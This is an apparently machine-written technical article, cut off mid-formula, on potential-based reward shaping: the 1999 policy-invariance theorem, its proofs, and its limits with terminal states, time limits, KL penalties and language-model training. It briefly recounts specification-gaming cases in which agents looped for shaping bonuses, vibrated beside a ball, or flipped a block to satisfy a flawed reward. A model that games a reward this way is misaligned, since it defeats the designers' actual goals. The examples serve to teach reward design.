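# Potential-based reward shaping and its limits when the shaping signal does not track output quality

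## Rewards, policies and the reasons for adding shaping rewards

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When the reward that defines a task comes late or rarely, a designer can add rewards for signs of progress, such as a simulated cyclist heading towards its destination or a language model writing a correct intermediate line of algebra. These additions can speed up learning a great deal, but they can also change what the program ends up doing, since the behaviour that collects the most added reward may never complete the task. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns each situation a number, called its potential, and the added reward is the change in potential from one situation to the next. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999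 that additions of this form do not change which behaviour is best for the task.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains all the information relevant to what happens next, so the learner can ignore how it got there. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) develops the general theory, but a toy problem is enough to define the main quantities.

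Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the example of a bicycle on a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Say there are four positions, numbered 1 to 4, with the goal beyond the fourth. The bicycle can move left or right. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100 and ends the episode. For now γ is 1, so the only penalty for delay is the −1 per move.

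A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the learner picks its next action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Under the policy "always go right", the return from position 1 is −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. The value function V(s) is the expected return if the learner follows a given policy from state s. For "always go right", it is 97, 98, 99 and 100 at the four positions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. At position 2, going right gives −1 + 99 = 98 and going left gives −1 + 97 = 96. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), compares taking action a first with following the policy from the start. At position 2, it is 0 for going right and −2 for going left, because going left adds two moves,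 one to the left and one back, each with a reward of −1.

An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. Its value function V∗ satisfies the Bellman equation,

V∗(s) = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s')],

where E stands for the average over possible next states. The value of a state is thus the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the learner lands. With γ = 0.9 in place of 1, the value of position 1 drops from 97 to about 70, because the 100 now lies three discounted steps away.

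### Text generation as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to a language model writing an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The transition appends that token to the text. This step is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model itself. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

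The reward is typically zero for every token until the last, when the finished text receives a single score, called an outcome reward. The score may come from an automatic check (the answer matches a known solution, or the code passes its tests), a reward model trained on human preferences, or another language model acting as judge. Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, as Yang and colleagues note, so every token in an answer has the same return, whatever the answer's length. With a smaller γ, the return at the first token would shrink as the answer grew longer, which would favour short answers. If the check is pass or fail and γ is 1, V(s) is the probability that the model will produce a passing answer if it continues from the current partial one.

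Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters directly. The model writes some answers. For each token, the algorithm computes the direction in parameter space that would make that token more likely in its context and multiplies it by an estimate of how good the choice was. It then moves the parameters a small step along the sum of the results. In theory, the multiplier should be Q. The simplest substitute is the return that followed, which is right on average but very noisy, and Murphy notes that the noise can slow learning. Subtracting a baseline such as V(s) reduces the noise and makes the multiplier an estimate of the advantage. Developers usually estimate V by training a second model, the critic, alongside the first.

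Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the answers receive rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. With a single outcome reward, every token of an answer gets this same number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) writes as δ, to keep the fraction defined. Such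 an all-fail group contributes no reward signal at all. (Division by the standard deviation has a further effect once small shaping rewards enter the group: it can make them large.)

### Why a late reward slows learning

All-fail groups are common on hard problems because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length if one bad step ruins it. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, completes a 20-step solution about 1.2% of the time, so about 91% of groups of eight contain no correct solution. At 40 steps, the model succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts.

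Even after finding a success, the learner must work out which of its decisions deserve the credit, a problem called temporal credit assignment. The later a reward arrives, the more decisions lie in between, and the weaker the evidence it provides about any one of them. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) defined the reward horizon to measure this delay. It is roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first. The horizon is 1 if the immediate reward reveals the best action, and as long as the whole task if all information arrives at the end. They built a learning algorithm whose need for experience grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states.

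The exponential arises because the algorithm makes each decision by trying every policy over the next stretch of the task and keeping the best. With two actions and no randomness, it must compare 8 sequences for a horizon of 3 and more than a million for a horizon of 20. Laud and DeJong designed the algorithm for analysis, and it would be impractical for training a language model. But they also found that a shorter horizon helped Q-learning, a standard method, and the result makes clear that the purpose of added rewards is to bring feedback closer to the decision.

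The idea came from animal training. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the term "shaping" to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that to teach a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement in the lever's direction. In reinforcement learning the designer writes a shaping reward F and trains on the sum

R' = R + F,

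where R is the base reward, the one the task had before anyone added to it. The analogy with animals is looser than it looks. A trainer changes the rewards as the animal improves, and the dog that once got a biscuit for walking towards the slippers eventually has to bring them. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. Designers therefore often fix F in advance and leave it in place, and a learner that trains for long enough will approach the best policy for R + F, which may be a poor one for R.

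### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known demonstration is in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their simulated cyclist had to learn to balance and to reach a distant goal at the same time. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

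In the row of positions, Klassen adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right except the final one, so these moves earn 2 while a move left still earns −1. One step right and one step back then gives a net reward of 1, and with γ = 1 the bicycle can repeat the pair forever and collect more than it would from any trip to the goal. Discounting does not reliably prevent this, because a small change in γ can determine whether the bonus ruins the task. At γ = 0.99, shuttling back and forth from position 1 is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999, the figures are about 501 and 106, so shuttling is worth more than reaching the goal.

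Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the failure on a 20 × 20 grid with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Reaching the goal earned a reward, and each move right or down earned a bonus of 1. Every shortest route consists only of those moves. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with the bonus reached the goal less and less often as training went on, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus.

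Ng, Harada and Russell gave a second example, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells. A soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball, since a player has to touch the ball to score. The robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, which produced many touches, but according to Parr it never tried to score.

Bonuses for ball play can avoid this problem. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) bred a team of simulated soccer players by genetic programming, a method that selects and recombines programs according to a fitness score. Their score gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but capped each bonus for the whole game, so a player that had reached the cap gained nothing from further touches. They also scaled the items so that each counted for more than all the lesser ones together. Per player, nearness to the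 ball was worth at most a thousandth of a point and kicking at most a hundredth, while winning was worth tens of points. The team placed mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, with one win, one loss and one draw. This scaling requires knowing in advance how much each bonus can add up to. A reward that the learner collects step by step has no such limit unless the designer builds one in, and Parr calls the balancing of scales "tricky in practice".

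### Shaping reward, base reward and quality

In both failures, the shaping reward rose while the base reward stayed the same. The result can also be bad when the base reward itself rises. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Removing every shaping reward would not have helped, because the error was in the definition of the task.

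The shaping reward, the base reward and overall output quality therefore do not always rise and fall together. Overall output quality means how good the finished result is by the standard people care about.

| Case | Shaping reward | Base reward | Quality people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Driving towards the goal | Reaching the goal | A ride that arrives |
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Scoring | Good soccer |
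| Lego stacking | Not at issue | Height of the red block's bottom face | Red block resting on blue |
| Written solution to a maths problem | Credit for intermediate lines | Final answer matches the key | A correct and sound solution |

Both kinds of gap can occur in the maths problem. A model can write lines that earn credit and still get the answer wrong, in which case the shaping reward diverges from the base reward. It can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, in which case the base reward diverges from quality. The 1999 theorem concerns only the first gap. It guarantees that adding a shaping reward of the right form will not change which policies are best for a given R.

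The designer decides which reward counts as the base, and people do not always agree on it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which the learner circled endlessly to hit the same green blocks and never finished the course. They class the reward for the blocks as a badly designed shaping reward, added to help with the race. Yang and colleagues use the same game to illustrate a reward function that is an imperfect proxy for the true objective. If the block reward is a shaping reward, a potential-based one would have kept the best policy on the course, but if it is part of the base reward R, the theorem implies that potential-based shaping would have preserved the circling.

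## The potential form and the proof that it preserves optimal policies

In the four-position bicycle task, a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal lets the bicycle accumulate reward by repeatedly stepping right and back, because it keeps the bonus when it retreats. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount for a retreat as it adds for the advance. Klassen gives the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move to the right then earns −1 + 3 = 2, as it did with the bonus, but a move to the left earns −1 − 3 = −4. The goal also has the potential 9, so the final move still earns 100.

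| | Base reward | With a bonus of 3 | With potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, short of the goal | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One step right and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight ride from position 1 | 97 | 106 | 106 |

A straight ride earns a total reward of 106 under either scheme. The schemes differ only in the reward for going back, and with potentials the loop has a total reward of −2, just as it did in the original task. Parr's general requirement for tasks without discounting is that the shaping rewards add up to zero around every cycle of states. Changes in potential always do, because a cycle ends at the same potential where it began.

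### The definition and the theorem

The definition that Ng, Harada and Russell gave in 1999 also allows for discounting. A shaping reward F is potential-based if there is a function Φ, which assigns a real number to each state, such that

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. The action a does not appear on the right, so two actions that lead to the same next state get the same shaping reward. The designer can choose Φ freely as long as its values are bounded, and the theorem covers a foolish choice as well as a sensible one.

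Parr notes that people sometimes omit the γ in the formula in practice. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the bicycle goes from position 1, with potential 0, to position 2, with potential 3, and back. The formula gives 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 for the advance and 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3 for the retreat. The retreat comes one step later, so its −3 is discounted to −2.97 and the two cancel. Without the γ in the formula, the advance gives 3 and the retreat is still discounted to −2.97, which leaves a net gain of 0.03 per loop. Omitting the γ is equivalent to giving the learner an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s) each time it arrives in a state s. This small reward encourages the learner to linger where the potential is high, and it grows with the size of the potentials.

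Let M be a task with base reward R, and let M′ be the same task with the reward R + F. The theorem makes two claims:

- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential-based, every optimal policy of M′ is optimal in M, and every optimal policy of M is optimal in M′.
- **Necessity.** If F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a base reward for which an optimal policy of M′ is not optimal in M.

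With γ = 1, Klassen's version of the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode and that the terminal potential is 0. The bicycle example violates both assumptions, but the optimal policy is still preserved. The goal potential of 9 adds 9 to the return of every completed ride, and a bicycle that shuttles forever loses 2 per loop with or without the potentials. But the guarantee can fail if episodes can end in states with different potentials.

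### Sufficiency, line by line

In this proof, Q(s, a) is the optimal action value in M and Q′(s, a) the optimal action value in M′. The maximum is over the next action a'. The proof begins with the Bellman equation for M:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a')].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. It does not depend on the next state, so it can go inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a')].

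Now add γΦ(s') inside the average and subtract it again. Since Φ(s') is the same for every next action, the subtracted copy can go inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, and R + F is the reward in M′. With H(s, a) as shorthand for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

H(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max H(s', a')].

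This is the Bellman equation for M′. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, that equation has only one bounded solution, the optimal action values of M′. So H must be Q′, which means that

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Within a state, every action loses the same amount, so whichever action was best before is still best. At position 2 of the chain, going right was worth 98 and going left 96. With the potentials, going right is worth 104 and going left 102. (Both lose Φ = 3 and gain the 9 that the goal potential adds to every ride.)

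This half of the result is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus (1975) studied ways to reduce computation when the transition probabilities are known, by converting a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus established a result similar to the 1999 result under the name "transformation method" and described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result again, added the necessity half, and used it to explain failures like the circling bicycle.

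### The same shift for every policy

The proof above is about optimal behaviour, but learners rarely reach the optimum. Adding up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ gives a stronger result:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, and the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does. Because this is true for every path, it is also true for the average over the paths a policy produces. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's state value and action values in state s by Φ(s).

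Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to gravity, where the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights at the two ends and not on the route. They also show why Φ must be bounded. In their example, the states are the integers, and a learner that leaves 0 in either direction must keep going that way. Every reward function in this world has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some Φ, including one that gives 1 for each step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. But the Φ that produces this reward grows so fast that γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 1/(1 − γ) instead of zero, so adding the reward can change which direction is better.

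*Reward Shaping* points out that with a bounded Φ, the gap between any policy and the best one is the same in both tasks. A bicycle that wastes one loop before riding to the goal scores 95, and the best policy scores 97. With the potentials, they score 104 and 106. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore equally close to optimal for the base reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential-based shaping preserves this ranking, so if a learner can represent only some policies, for example because its neural network is small, the best of those is the same with and without shaping.

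Shaping shifts the return by the same amount only for paths that share a start state. A language model's start state is the prompt, so two answers to the same prompt lose the same Φ(s₀), while answers to different prompts may lose different amounts. So a higher shaped return on one prompt than on another does not show that the model answers the first prompt better.

### Necessity and the three-state counterexample

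Ng, Harada and Russell state the necessity claim in their abstract as a warning that, unless the designer knows more about the task, adding a shaping reward of any form other than the potential one "may yield suboptimal policies". This means that for each such reward someone could construct a task in which it leads to a suboptimal policy, not that it does so in every task.

The construction needs only three states. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use it to extend the theorem to games with several players, where potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). With one player it works as follows. From state 1, one action leads directly to state 3, where the episode ends. The other action leads to state 2, and from there to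 state 3. Write F₁₂ for the shaping reward on the move from state 1 to state 2, and so on. Define

Δ = F₁₂ + γF₂₃ − F₁₃,

the amount by which the shaping rewards favour the detour. A potential-based F with terminal potential 0 would make Δ zero, since both routes start and end in the same place. If Δ is not zero, let the base reward be Δ/2 for the direct move and 0 for everything else.

Suppose F gives a reward of 3 for the move to state 2 and 0 for every other move, with γ = 1. Then Δ = 3, and the base reward for the direct move is 1.5. In the original task, the direct route is optimal because it returns 1.5 and the detour returns 0. Adding F raises the detour's return to 3, so the detour becomes optimal. If Δ is negative, the detour is optimal in the original task and the direct route becomes optimal once F is added. The example works because the base reward is large enough to determine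 the optimal route by itself but too small to outweigh F.

Ng, Harada and Russell's argument assumes that nothing is known about the transitions, so any state could lead to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone who builds a grid world, for example, knows that the learner cannot jump across the board, even if the position of the walls is uncertain. Jenner and colleagues prove that the potential form is still the only safe one under a much weaker condition. The condition is that whenever a state could lead to either of two next states, there are different actions that could lead to each. A grid with unknown walls meets this condition, so knowing that it is a grid gives the designer no extra freedom in choosing the shaping reward.

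They also give an equivalent test. F is safe for every base reward and all the transitions the designer considers possible if and only if every policy earns the same when F is the only reward. The bicycle bonus fails this test because, with the bonus as the only reward, a bicycle that shuttles back and forth earns more than one that rides to the goal.

### When another form does no harm

A bonus that fails this test can still preserve the best policy in a particular task. If each move to the right earns a bonus of 1 instead of 3, stepping forward and back loses 1 point net, and the best policy is still to ride to the goal. If the penalty per step were a quarter of a point instead of 1 point, the same loop would gain half a point. Whether the bonus changes the best policy therefore depends on the base reward, which is why the theorem has to quantify over tasks.

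For a single known task, Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes are harmless. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one, R₁, if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ is the value function of the changed task. The old best actions must attain it, and all others must fall short.

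They state this for γ below 1, but the arithmetic for the chain is simplest with γ = 1. With a bonus of 1, moves right that don't reach the goal earn 0, and Ψ = 100 at all four positions works. Going right gives 0 + 100, which equals Ψ, and going left gives −1 + 100, which is less. With a bonus of 3, no Ψ works. Going right from position 1 has to be optimal, so Ψ(1) = 2 + Ψ(2). Going left from position 2 has to be suboptimal, so −1 + Ψ(1) < Ψ(2). Substituting the first into the second gives 1 + Ψ(2) < Ψ(2), which is impossible.

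The condition allows far more shaping rewards than the potential form does, but a designer must know which actions are optimal to use it, and a designer who already knows that has little need for shaping.

Skalse and colleagues also describe S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 5 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 5 from the reward for the other leaves every action value unchanged. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because the change is safe only for those probabilities; if one outcome becomes more likely, the average reward changes.

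They mainly study the reverse problem. Reward learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour or human judgements, but no amount of data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same data. They call this partial identifiability. The table gives some of their results for a fixed task. In a noisy comparison, a judge is more likely to choose the worse of two trajectories when their returns are close.

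| Known to the observer | Changes of reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Action values | S'-redistribution |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that satisfies the condition on Ψ, including potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant |
| The optimal policy under an entropy bonus | S'-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| Returns of complete trajectories | Potential-based shaping with potential 0 at every start, and any change to transitions that cannot occur |
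| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at every start, and any change to transitions that cannot occur |

Potential-based shaping is not in the first row because it changes the action values by Φ(s), although it preserves the optimal policy. The learned values from shaped and unshaped runs should therefore differ.

S'-redistribution can also cause problems when a learned reward is used in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that is correct up to S'-redistribution in the old environment can assign any average reward to actions whose transitions differ in the new one. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves the optimal policies under any transitions.

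### Entropy and KL penalties

Developers who train language models often do not maximize reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The reward at each step becomes

r − (1/β) log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a, and β sets how weak the penalty is. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability over many actions.

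With a penalty of this kind, the best policy is no longer the one with the highest return, so the 1999 proof does not apply directly. We can still show that shaping preserves the ranking of policies by adding up the shaping rewards. The penalty depends on the policy's probabilities and the states it visits, not on the shaping reward, so adding F changes every policy's penalized return from a given start state by the same −Φ(s₀). The argument also holds for answers of finite length with γ = 1, provided the terminal potential is 0.

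Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding theorem. The penalized version of the optimal action value again drops by Φ(s), and the optimal policy is

π∗(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ π₀(a'|s) exp(βQ∗(s, a')),

with the sum over all actions a'. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q∗ multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. Take two actions with penalized values 1 and 0, β = 1 and a reference policy that favours neither. The better action gets a probability of about 0.73. If shaping reduces the values to −4 and −5, it is still 0.73.

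Rescaling the reward, by contrast, can change the optimal policy when there is a penalty, although doubling every reward has no effect on the optimal policies without one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, with a penalty, multiplying the reward by a number above 1 tends to make the optimal policy less random. In the example, values of 2 and 0 would raise the better action's probability to about 0.88. Doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty, so a developer who rescales a reward while adding a potential should not attribute the result to the potential.

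Adamczyk and colleagues also state the converse, that any shaping reward that leaves a task's penalized optimum unchanged must be potential-based. This is slightly too strong, since Skalse and colleagues show that S'-redistribution also leaves it unchanged. This exception does not matter for text generation, where appending a token has only one possible outcome, so S'-redistribution cannot change the reward for any transition that can occur.

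### What the theorem leaves open

Ranking policies correctly does not ensure that a learner finds a good one quickly. Suppose a designer gets the potentials backwards and assigns 9, 6, 3 and 0 to the four positions and 0 to the goal. Each move to the right short of the goal earns −4, each move to the left earns 2, and the final move earns 100. Riding straight to the goal remains the best policy, with a return of 88. But until a learner reaches the goal, it is rewarded for moving left and penalized for moving right.

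Parr concedes that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy is unchanged. That is reassuring only if training lasts long enough. If training stops before the bicycle first reaches the goal, the learned policy may well be worse than it would have been without shaping, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Even a good potential may not speed up learning. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q and V, so, as *Reward Shaping* notes, the advantage Q − V is unchanged. A policy-gradient algorithm using the true advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping. Any benefit has to come from better estimates of the advantages or, in other algorithms, from better exploration.

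Potential-based shaping cannot correct a base reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model writes solutions to maths problems and earns 1 if the final answer matches the key. A designer who also wants sound reasoning adds a potential that is higher when the lines so far are correct, with the terminal potential set to 0. With γ = 1, a sound solution with the right answer has a total return of 1 − Φ(prompt), and so does a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel. The potential can affect which kind of solution the model learns first, but a policy that always reaches the right answer through cancelling errors is still optimal. To make optimal policies reason soundly, the designer has to change the base reward.

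## Setting the potential at the end of an episode

Over an episode of T steps that ends in state s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the potentials in between cancel (a telescoping sum). The start state fixes −Φ(s₀), but the learner's actions influence γᵀΦ(s_T), since they affect where the episode ends and how long it takes. That term would vanish in a task that never ends, but it remains in the return when an episode stops.

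### Two endings with different potentials

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which the remaining term can change the optimal policy. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to ending g₁ and the other to ending g₂.

| Ending | Base reward | Terminal potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 109 |

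Without shaping, g₂ is better by 100. With shaping, the learner prefers g₁ whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, which means any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1).

This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, whose proof still works if an ended episode counts as staying in its final state forever. The learner would then receive γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) at every further step, and the discounted sum of these rewards, −γᵀΦ(s_T), cancels the remaining term. But training programs reset the task as soon as it ends, so the learner never receives these rewards. With γ = 1, each of them would be zero, so the term would remain even if the learner stayed in the final state forever. Klassen therefore adds the condition that the terminal potential be zero when γ = 1.

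Grześ says that Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable since there are no such moves. But the shaping reward for the move into the goal also depends on the goal's potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treats the condition on terminal states as a later qualification rather than part of the original theorem.

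Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the shaping reward from the final move, but this only shifts the problem back one step. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) − Φ(s₀), so potentials of 1,000 and 10 on the states just before the two endings can cause the same problem.

Games with several players have the same problem. Grześ uses a two-step game that ends with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, no Nash equilibrium leads to the −10 ending, because the first player can do better by choosing differently at the start. A large enough potential on that ending creates a new equilibrium in which both players act to reach it.

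### Terminal potentials that preserve the optimum

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_T₋₁), which cancels the accumulated potential, and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). If the goal in the bicycle task has potential 0 instead of 9, the final move earns 100 − 9 = 91, and the straight ride earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping. A state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there, and it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

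With γ = 1, giving every ending the same potential C is also safe, because the shaping rewards sum to C − Φ(s₀). Grześ derives this by multiplying each ending's potential by the probability that the policy ends there. These probabilities add up to 1, so equal potentials contribute C under every policy. This assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode, since otherwise C is never added. With γ below 1, an ending after T steps contributes γᵀC, so a positive C favours short episodes. For example, with γ = 0.99 and C = 10, the contribution is about 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100.

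If the only base reward is an outcome reward R, the terminal potential can also be kR for any positive number k. With γ = 1, the return becomes

R + kR − Φ(s₀) = (1 + k)R − Φ(s₀),

which ranks policies as R does. Other rewards or costs can invalidate this argument. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and pays 0.3 for each web search. If it answers at once, it is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If it searches twice, it is always right and earns 0.4. With k = 1, these returns become 1.0 and 1.4, so searching becomes optimal. A KL penalty causes the same difficulty, because a larger outcome reward makes the penalty weaker by comparison.

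Adding a constant to every reward can have the same effect as a bad terminal potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in an episodic task it gives terminal states a nonzero potential. With γ = 0.99, adding 3 to every reward in the bicycle task makes the straight ride worth about 106 and riding back and forth forever worth 200.

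A zero terminal potential also has a drawback. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point, and its method deliberately keeps terminal potentials nonzero.

### Time limits

Training programs often stop an episode because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes termination, where the task ends, from truncation, where the program cuts off an episode that could have continued. A cut at step H leaves γᴴΦ(s_H) in the return, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that this term depends on the policy. Longer episodes reduce its effect if γ is below 1, but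 not if γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, 37% of the last potential remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

The right potential at the cut depends on the purpose of the time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the learner should do as well as it can before time runs out, and it needs the remaining time as an input. With this input, the paper's simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, although it would have fallen had the episode continued. If the limit only serves to make training more varied, the learner should act as though the task continued. The algorithm should then replace the missing rewards with its estimate of the last state's value, which is called bootstrapping. A hopper trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned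 to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

In the bicycle task, suppose that γ is 1, the goal's potential is 0, and time runs out just as the bicycle moves from position 2 (potential 3) to position 3 (potential 6). With bootstrapping, the algorithm adds the shaped value of position 3, which is 99 − 6 = 93.

| Purpose of the limit | Total if position 3 keeps its potential of 6 | Total if its potential is set to 0 |
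|---|---|---|
| Part of the task, nothing added | 2 | −4 (correct) |
| Training device, 93 added | 95 (correct) | 89 |

The correct totals are −4 and 95, which are the unshaped totals, −1 and 98, minus the 3 for position 2. Grześ recommends a potential of zero at step limits, as do Müller and Kudenko. That is right when the algorithm counts no rewards after the cutoff, but an algorithm that bootstraps from shaped values should keep the usual potential.

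If a developer marks an answer wrong whenever it reaches a language model's length limit, that limit is part of the task. The unfinished text then needs a safe terminal potential, just as a finished answer does.

### Different discount factors in shaping and training

The terms also fail to cancel if the shaping formula uses one discount factor, γ_F, and training uses another, γ. The shaping rewards then add up to

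γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)].

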